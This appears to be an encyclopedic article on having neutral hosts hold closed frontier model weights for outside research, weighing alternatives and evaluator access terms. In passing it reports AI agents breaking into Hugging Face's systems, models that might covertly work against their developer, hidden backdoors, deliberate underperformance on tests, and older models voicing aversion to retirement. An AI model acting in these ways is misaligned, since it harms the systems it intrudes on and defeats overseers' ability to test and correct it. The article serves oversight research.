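# Depositing closed frontier model weights with a neutral third-party host

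## What it means to deposit model weights with an outside host

Depositing a model's weights means placing a copy on machines run by an outside body, so that researchers can study the model there without taking it away. The proposal concerns closed AI models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this with their most capable models, and few people outside these companies can examine how the models work inside. A university, a national laboratory or another neutral body could hold a copy and run outsiders' experiments on it. People dispute whether developers should agree to this and whose machines should hold the copy.

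### Weights, and what an API leaves out

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long stack of layers, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The layers multiply these numbers by other numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a complete copy of the model.

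Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through a controlled interface, either a chat product or an application programming interface (API). The report came out of workshops at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google. A company can have both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, for example, keeps its leading models closed but has published the weights of its gpt-oss family.

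Through an API, a researcher's program sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. To produce that text, the model computes a vast quantity of intermediate numbers, called activations, which stay on the developer's machines. A developer could return some internal numbers along with the answer, and OpenAI has at times returned the probabilities behind each word. But an ordinary commercial API reveals almost nothing about how the model produced its answer.

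The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. At half precision, a common format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes and Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes. A format with one byte per parameter would halve both figures. Developers of closed models seldom publish their parameter counts, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), whose authors include Google staff, states that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

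Two terabytes fit on one ordinary solid-state drive. Running the model is harder, because the weights must be in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them would hold the weights with no room for anything else. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) likewise estimates several terabytes of GPU memory, spread over a cluster of linked machines. Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that the US National Science Foundation funds so that academics can experiment on the internals of large models.

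### One experiment from start to finish

A deposit involves three parties. The developer trained the model and owns the weights. The host runs the machines that hold the deposited copy. The researcher, perhaps an academic or a safety evaluator, has a question that cannot be answered from the model's outputs alone. A short worked example in Bau's memo shows how the three would deal with one another, using an imaginary model with one trillion parameters.

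The developer delivers the weights, and the code to run them, over an encrypted link or on a physical drive. The host loads the weights into GPU memory, where they stay ready for use. The deposited copy is a fixed version, which makes experiments easier to repeat than on a commercial API, where the developer can change the model at any time.

The researcher then writes a program on her own computer, which never receives the model's weights. The program refers to the model by name. In Bau's example, it sends the prompt "hello". At a chosen layer, it replaces one component's output with numbers the researcher supplies and saves the attention map, a record of how strongly each position in the text draws on the others. It then uses the model's final scores to compute a measure the researcher has defined, and works backwards to the gradient, which is how much that measure would change if each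 inserted number changed slightly. Before the real run, NNsight, the programming library that NDIF uses, tests these steps on a version of the model without weights to fix the order in which the researcher's steps and the model's steps will interleave.

The host runs a researcher's code on the machines that hold the weights, between one layer of the model and the next, while also processing other users' requests. It sends back only what she asked to save. If the layer is 16,000 numbers wide, the gradient for one position takes up about 32 kilobytes, roughly one part in sixty million of the model's size.

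In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a submission to the US government on its AI Action Plan, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) place this design between the two usual options, open-weight release and a commercial API. An open-weight release makes the parameters and the calculation public, and a commercial API hides both. In their design, the parameters stay private, but researchers working inside the host's system can see and alter the calculation. The provider can monitor use and cap how much data leaves the system (an egress limit). Without some such control, a program allowed to read any number inside the model could extract the weights.

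### How deep the access goes

Where the model sits is one matter, and how much of it a researcher may touch is another. With black-box access she sees only outputs. Grey-box access lets her see or change some of the internals, and white-box access all of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, built a scale of three Access Levels on these terms. Each level also covers the information that an evaluator receives and the time allowed. (The scale has nothing to do with RAND's SL1 to SL5, which grade how well an organisation guards its weights.)

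In the scale, fine-tuning means further training on chosen data, and a loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next word, and log-probabilities are those scores converted to probabilities and expressed as logarithms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, including earlier checkpoints and versions without harmlessness training; read its reasoning text; switch safety filters on and off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, description of safety measures, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
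| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | AL1, plus tool configurations, run-time settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, direct inspection of the safety filters | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

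Charnock and colleagues based the levels on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the word. They match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to something more innovative. They think companies could offer AL2 today. They write that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model, and that the evidence of it uncovering harmful behaviour comes from open models. They worked from public information, so they may have missed a private arrangement.

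The boundaries between the levels are less clear than in the table. Charnock and colleagues class reading activations as a grey-box method but leave it out of their list for AL2. Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the scale, include selected activations in AL2 and add reading and rewriting the weights in AL3. Charnock and colleagues do not mention the weights in their AL3 list. This difference matters greatly for a deposit. A researcher can read every activation and gradient, and retrain the model on her own loss function, without opening the weights file. AL3 as Hurel and colleagues describe it would also let her read the weights, which the developer wants to protect.

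A deposit could supply the model access of AL3 and ease the shortage of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A deposit would not by itself supply the information, because training data and internal test reports stay with the developer unless it hands those over too. White-box access also doesn't require a deposit. A developer can keep the parameters on its own servers and offer access through a special API or to visitors on its premises.

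### Escrow and cloud hosting

Two established services resemble a deposit. One is software escrow. *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from Escode, which sells the service, describes it as a contract between a developer, a client and an independent agent. The agent stores the source code and gives it to the client only if a named event occurs, such as the developer's insolvency. Escode now markets the same protection for AI model weights. A deposit differs from escrow because the host runs its copy every day instead of only storing it, and the researcher never receives the copy.

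Commercial cloud hosting is technically closer to depositing weights with an outside host. Amazon's Bedrock service offers customers models from several developers. According to AWS's documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon keeps a separate account for each developer in each region, copies the developer's software for running and training the model into it, and gives the developer no access to that account. Commercial clouds therefore already hold closed weights on machines that the developers do not run. But Bedrock customers send prompts and receive completions much as they would through the developer's own API, so a researcher who uses the model there gets no more access to its activations.

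### What exists today

As of October 2026, nobody appears to run a standing facility where outside researchers can study the internals of deposited closed weights. The public hosts best suited to this purpose serve open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric says it provides access to the internals of open-source models, and it lists Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B among them. Bau's memo left closed models to a later stage. Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois, has opened a service that runs AI models for scientists. MeriTalk's *DOE's Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers* lists the service's outside models as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which all have public weights.

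The closest precedent in hardware is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, to be shared by scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. By August 2025, Venado was running o3, a closed model, on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). However, the scientists use the model for national security research rather than studying the model itself.

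The US government also tests closed models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with five developers and has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers supply versions with weaker safeguards, and the newest agreements allow tests in classified environments. Developers need not transfer their weights for these tests.

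Evaluators seldom obtain a copy of frontier weights at all. Trask and colleagues write that those who do tend to have deep relationships with the owner, for instance as its employees. To their knowledge, no external evaluator has received frontier weights in the clear, meaning unencrypted, for the purpose of protecting a benchmark. (A benchmark is a set of test questions, and it loses its value if a developer trains on them, which is why an evaluator might prefer to run the model privately.)

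That statement is narrower than it may look, because Trask and colleagues also say that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, including probing activations. This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' finding that outsiders had not piloted white-box access to a closed model, unless Trask and colleagues are counting evaluators on the developer's own staff, as their example suggests. Their own pilot, a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on Google's cloud, so it did not put the weights on an independent host's machines either.

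### Four places to put the weights

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research India project on keeping test questions secret, sorts the options by whom or what the participants have to trust: the model's owner, the test data's owner, a third party that receives both the model and the data unencrypted, or the hardware. A plain deposit relies on a trusted third party. There are four current proposals for research on closed models.

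| Arrangement | Who owns the machines? | Who holds the decryption key? | Who approves the experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral public host | A university, public laboratory or similar body | The host | The host, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Weights stay with the developer | The developer, or a cloud company it rents from | The developer | The developer |
| Government secure facility | A government agency or its laboratory | The agency | The agency |
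| Host that cannot read the weights | An outside host or a commercial cloud | The processor, which makes a key at start-up and destroys it at shutdown | The developer and the researcher together |

These entries describe the basic arrangements. A contract could change them, for instance by giving the developer a veto over experiments at a public host.

The key has its own column because ordinary processors work on decrypted numbers. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but once the model is running, whoever administers the machine can in principle read them from memory. A secure enclave, a processor mode that encrypts data in use, is a way to prevent this. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, either side may start the enclave, and whoever does gains only the power to switch it off. The chip issues a signed report of the software it is running, called an attestation, which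 both sides check before the weights go in. Code runs only after both sides have approved it.

Rajore and colleagues also tried secure multi-party computation, which needs no trusted machine. The parties exchange scrambled messages and learn only the result. On Llama2-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters, this took 12.3 seconds per test item, against 0.05 seconds on a trusted third party's machine, and the full test of 5,153 items generated nearly 200 terabytes of traffic. They call this overhead tractable. It looks prohibitive for a model more than a hundred times larger, and for researchers who want to run thousands of experiments on it.

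## The case for a neutral public host

In his July 2024 memo, Bau objected to both of the usual ways of releasing a model. Closed weights prevent outside scrutiny and leave knowledge of the largest systems with a few firms. He feared that society would then struggle to explain new problems. But a company that publishes its weights cannot take them back. Stability AI published the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and people used it to make deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. The company had no practical way to stop them because so many people had copied the model.

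Bau argued that a host could avoid both faults by letting researchers probe a model's internals without giving them a copy. The host can cut off a user who misuses the model, or withdraw the model. This holds only while the weights stay with the host. If someone steals them, the developer loses control of the model as Stability AI did, but without having chosen to release it. Bau relies mainly on the egress limit to guard against theft.

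Bau also preferred a standing facility to a series of commissioned audits because most safety testing looks for dangers that somebody has already thought of. He was more worried about dangers nobody had thought of, and he expected a large and varied group of researchers to be better at finding them. That is plausible, but the memo gives no example of outsiders finding a danger this way after the developer had missed it.

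### Why the host should have nothing to sell

Bau's argument for neutrality is commercial. Companies that build products on a large model often fine-tune it with their own data, and they are reluctant to show that data to a model developer who may become a competitor. Bau therefore wanted hosts that had no incentive to compete with either side and could protect the secrets of both. NDIF's service would be the first, and other providers could join later. He thought closed developers would gain too, because customers would invest more in a model they could inspect and control.

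The same reasoning applies to safety research. An evaluator who runs her code on the developer's machines may reveal what she is testing for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) warns that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. A neutral host could keep her experiment hidden from the developer. But a university host that depends on developers for its next deposit has a reason not to upset them, so neutrality would require secure funding as well as the right kind of institution.

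### What researchers could not do from outside

Casper and colleagues sorted techniques for examining a model by the access each requires. One of their categories is de facto white-box access, in which a researcher can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

| Technique | Least access that permits it |
|---|---|
| Standard test questions; attacks written by hand | Black-box |
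| Attacks found by trial and error, or developed on another model | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by the probabilities of the model's outputs | Grey-box |
| Attacks guided by gradients | De facto white-box |
| Attacks that alter the activations directly | De facto white-box |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts compute) | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning, for example to revive abilities that safety training suppressed | De facto white-box |
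| Copying the parameters | Full white-box |

Under this classification, a researcher at a well-designed host lacks only a copy of the weights. This strongly supports the technical side of Bau's proposal. But Casper and colleagues also wrote that nobody yet knew how to build an interface that was flexible and secure enough, and they expected that developers could offer this access from their own servers.

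Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, illustrates the difference between black-box access and access to a model's activations. An auditor may want to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, she can only try examples, and a thousand clean answers do not rule out a bad one. With access to the activations, she can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, she has better evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

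*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for any informative audit. The tests show how the system behaves, and an auditor can use the same ones whatever the model's design. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box testing. Researchers also have ways around the lack of access. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found through gradient searches on an open model and also worked on the closed ones.

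*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access researchers wanted, drawing on 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model they studied. Another 22 papers used open-source models, 6 used an API and 6 used a mixture. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, and only one of the 18 academic papers used a model built in-house. The sample leans towards insiders because Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them.

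Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on. One described studying how models keep track of variables, such as when a user says x stands for one word and y for another. GPT-4 did this easily, but large open models struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task. Interviewees also wanted stable versions, the scores behind each output, fine-tuning, sets of related models and more information about training.

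However, some of these findings weaken the case for a deposit. Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability research needed the deepest access, but that a shortage of large models was not yet holding it back because its methods worked mostly on very small ones. They mainly recommended that developers provide a research API. They mentioned an independent body as one possible way to share access without spreading dangerous capabilities, but warned that it could break competition law or entrench the leading companies.

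In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers and recorded how well the largest open-weight model in each did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. They suggest this was partly because very large models are difficult to run.

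This is good evidence for a shared facility but much weaker evidence for putting closed weights in it, because in 2024 most of these researchers weren't using the best weights they could download for free. Bau co-wrote both this paper and Casper and colleagues' paper, so Bucknall and Trager's interviews are more independent evidence of demand.

### What has changed since 2024

The principle is now much less controversial. Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set priorities for AI safety research reported a firm academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny, and agreement that secure infrastructure can provide that access. How much access each kind of evaluation needs and who would do the engineering remained open. They noted a gap between the infrastructure that people know how to build and what anyone has put into use, but did not say that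 closing it requires a neutral host.

Practice has moved more slowly. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and described developers who still restrict access because of security fears and evaluators who lack the information they need.

Open-weight models have improved a lot. The Singapore participants put them 3 to 12 months behind the closed frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. An academic can now download a capable model to study how it keeps track of variables. The need for closed weights is therefore narrower than it was in 2023. It is strongest for questions about the newest abilities or about a particular commercial model that many people use.

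### Replication, cost and consent

Someone who wants to check a published result needs the model that produced it, and commercial models do not last long. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) records that Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, when it was one year old. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). From 1 December, Google will send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, which is more awkward for a scientist because an old experiment will still run but its answers will come from the wrong model.

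A frozen deposit becomes valuable mainly after a model is retired, because an API can offer stable versions while the model is on sale. Anthropic's dated model names, for example, already refer to fixed snapshots. Bau lists automatic model updates among the benefits of his design because they allow a quick response to new risks, but the host would also have to keep the old version so that researchers could replicate earlier results.

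A shared facility also helps small groups. Few university departments could run the hardware for a trillion-parameter model for a single project. If the host keeps one copy loaded, many groups can use it in turn or at once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that sharing a loaded model removed nearly all of the set-up time and made a standard experiment faster for models of three billion parameters or more. But a developer already has the model loaded and could share it in the same way, so the savings are a reason for shared access in general rather than for a neutral host.

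Neutrality matters most in deciding which experiments to allow. A developer who controls the machines can refuse any experiment, including one likely to embarrass it, and Casper and colleagues argue that developers have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it. With a deposit, the developer could agree once to a set of rules and let the host judge each proposal. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* had already suggested that a trusted and neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to permit. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also urged policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme.

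An independent committee could make those decisions while the weights stayed with the developer, but the developer could still switch the service off. A host with its own copy would be harder to overrule, though how much harder depends on the contract. Under NDIF's existing rules, researchers need the provider's authorisation to use each model. A developer who could withdraw that authorisation at will would keep most of its veto.

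### Depositing only retired models

One compromise is to deposit only models that the developer no longer sells. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, but it does not promise to give outsiders access to the weights or to store a copy elsewhere. TecAdmin's calendar shows when OpenAI's and Google's models become unavailable, but not whether those companies keep the weights.

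Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights would also end if the company did. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi suggested that Anthropic arrange for others to take custody of the weights in that case. A neutral host could fill that role, and could let researchers use the models while Anthropic still exists.

Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, 22 months after release, but still offers to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant API requests liberally but makes no similar commitment for other models, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. Continued access helps people who study the model's behaviour, but not those who study its internals. A deposit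 would move the cost to the host, which could store retired models cheaply and load each one only when somebody needed it.

How much a developer would risk depends on what "previous-generation" means. Anthropic released seven Opus models between May 2025 and July 2026, roughly one every ten weeks, so the model before the latest may be only a few months old and still earning money. Depositing a fully retired model would risk less. The examples above were about 12 to 22 months old at retirement, and the best open-weight models will usually have caught up by then. A thief would therefore gain little that he could not download, though he might still learn something about how the developer designs its newer systems. A researcher who only wants a capable model to study would gain little from the deposit for the same reason.

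A deposited model would be especially useful to researchers interested in that model or its relatives. They could check earlier findings, or test whether interpretability methods developed on open models work on a commercial one. They could also compare generations. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models express more aversion to their own retirement than newer ones, and suggests that the newer models may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic says that it partly addresses such behaviour through training, which offers a simpler explanation. Comparing the activations of both generations might help separate a change in how the models represent retirement from a change in how they talk about it.

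Such comparisons need documentation as well as weights. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to a type of training that it later emerged the model had never received. Another group could not properly compare two OpenAI model families because it did not know whether they shared a base model. A deposit of a retired model would need to include a record of how the developer trained each version, which developers may find easier to release once the model is off the market.

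Studying a retired model cannot show whether a model about to go on sale is dangerous, or explain a fault in one that people are using today. *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between what laboratory employees and outsiders can use, and calls for parity within 6 to 12 months. A library of models retired after a year or more would not narrow that gap.

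## The case for leaving the weights with the developer

A researcher who wants to study a model before its release has to go through the company building it. Opponents of deposits would keep this arrangement after release too. The developer would keep the weights, and researchers would work with them over a network or in person.

Security is the most obvious reason. The developer has to guard its own copy either way, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. Charnock and colleagues accept that someone who can read a model's activations and gradients can more easily reverse-engineer it, but they think API access and on-site work can reduce the risk.

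A host would also struggle to keep up with changes to a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that evaluators test a version too different from the one released. The problem is greater for anyone studying training. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, sample checkpoints from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Checkpoints are versions saved during training. If the model had a trillion parameters, a host would have to receive and protect another 2 terabytes for each checkpoint.

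The developer already has the code, the hardware and engineers who know how to run the model. It also has safety records that are not in the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale. A university with a perfect copy of the weights would have none of these records. For an audit, the need for them is a better reason to go to the developer than the cost of hardware, but it matters less to a scientist who only wants to know how the model works.

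Visitors take up staff time, and Charnock and colleagues say that companies may have few people who can set up the necessary safeguards. They suggest a dedicated liaison and standard procedures. But the developer's engineers would also have to help an outside host, at least whenever it received a new kind of model.

### APIs, visits and embedded evaluators

A research API would return the model's internal numbers as well as its text. The researcher in Bau's example could run her experiment from her own computer, with the developer hosting the model instead of a third party. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have sometimes offered parts of this access, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers.

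Remote access also brings everyday security problems. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes evaluators who lose their passwords to phishing, keep credentials in an unsecured folder or accidentally post an API key. These problems are not a reason to prefer the developer to a neutral host, since the host's users would also log in remotely.

Supervised work on the developer's premises avoids most of these problems. Charnock and colleagues point to methods that other industries use for sensitive inspections, including document rooms, escorts, personnel screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site work the preferred format for similar reasons. The developer keeps full control over access to the weights and training data, and people are less likely to take data away.

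Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation "currently unfeasible" for political reasons. No international body has the authority over AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency has over nuclear material, and governments may see foreign inspectors as spies or as a threat to their sovereignty. These are obstacles to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell consider voluntary visits technically feasible and recommend them, with deeper access than evaluators usually get, until governments agree on something stronger.

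Nationality restrictions can still disrupt voluntary work. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. A similar order would both keep a foreign evaluator out of the developer's offices and cut off her API account.

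Short visits also have limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the reading to AI agents. One investigator said these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

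Embedding is meant to give outside evaluators more time and context. They work inside the company for weeks or months, using some of the same systems as its staff.

### What outsiders usually get

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When developers share more, they usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and seldom disclose the terms. They can also influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

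Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators who test models before release usually had black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning text, and had days rather than weeks to do the work. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days. Evaluators also had to take some things on trust. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is much less useful than seeing those results.

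Government institutes have had somewhat deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute and the US CAISI test several versions of their safety filters, and gave them details of the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists both institutes among its outside testers and says that assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as final release candidates. This access goes beyond what a commercial API provides, but neither example involves reading a model's activations.

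Access had begun to improve before the summer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning text, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers decided which of that information METR could publish.

### The commitments of September 2026

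On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

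By the end of November both companies had evaluators under agreement, on very different terms.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing risks, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
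| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Testing whether models could covertly work against the company, over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| METR at OpenAI | Looking for misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, within agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Reviewing internal alignment tests, over six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
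| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing model internals to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. But so far only METR has this level of access. Excluding model architecture would also seriously handicap interpretability research, because a researcher who wants to change what happens at a particular layer needs to know how the layers fit together.

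Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

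Apollo's four months at OpenAI are far longer than the maximum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues found. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

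These terms are reasonable for a negotiated study, but employees do not work under them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded they fell short of Altman's promise.

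Goodfire's work is the most relevant to a deposit. Its interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models at OpenAI, which could help fill the gap in white-box testing that Charnock and colleagues found. If this goes well, it will weaken the claim that such research needs a neutral host. However, Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and a contractor who helps a company debug its models lacks a scientist's freedom to choose what to study.

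Even when an evaluator has deep access, the public may still be unable to check its conclusions. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before the September commitments and is separate from them. Anthropic left METR free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

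### Studying an open-weight model instead

Outsiders might not need a deposit or an invitation if they could learn the same things from a downloadable model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, near the lower end of the Singapore participants' range of 3 to 12 months. RUSI cautions that estimates of the lag are widely cited but disputed. It adds that some open-weight models are approaching the frontier in cybersecurity tests, but closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

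The availability of open-weight models is a strong argument against deposits for research on general questions about how language models work. A model four months behind the frontier is good enough for most of these questions, and a researcher can use it however she likes without asking permission.

The argument is much weaker for questions about one particular model. For example, studying Llama will not reveal whether Claude has a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to be very hard to detect from a model's outputs, even for an evaluator who has all of its training data. An evaluator also has to study the model itself to find out whether it deliberately does badly on tests or whether its developer's safety training had side effects. METR's study of OpenAI's training run is about faults of this kind, including any that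 OpenAI's own monitoring missed.

At its recent pace, Anthropic would also typically release one or two more Opus models in the four months before open-weight models matched the current one. People worried about the newest abilities could study them in open-weight models only after millions of people had started using them.

Outsiders therefore still need to examine closed models, but they could do so on the developer's machines.

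### Access at the developer's discretion

The main objection to keeping the weights on the developer's machines is that the developer decides who uses them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The second measure would protect trade secrets but would also prevent the same team from comparing two companies' models directly. Remote researchers would have no more privacy, because a developer that runs a research API can record every query.

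An evaluator who depends on developers' invitations may become cautious even if nobody can veto her report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. But they also wrote that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their own account is better evidence of the problem than a critic's suspicion.

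These programmes mostly leave out academics. The evaluators in the table are specialist organisations with defined assessments, and none is a university. A professor who wants to know how a closed model keeps track of variables has no obvious place in the programmes, although a research API could serve her if a developer chose to offer one.

A neutral host would give the professor somewhere to apply and would keep the developer from seeing her queries. It would do less for METR, because the evidence Anthropic redacted came from internal data and staff interviews, which a host would not have. A developer could also still refuse to deposit its next model.

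The law could limit the developer's discretion without moving the weights. RUSI points out that under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can require access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. RUSI also says developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

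## The case for a government secure facility

A government agency could hold a copy of a model's weights and let researchers study it in guarded rooms like those it uses for classified documents. This would go further than demanding access to the model on the developer's machines. Supporters think the most dangerous thieves work for foreign states, and that only another state can keep them out.

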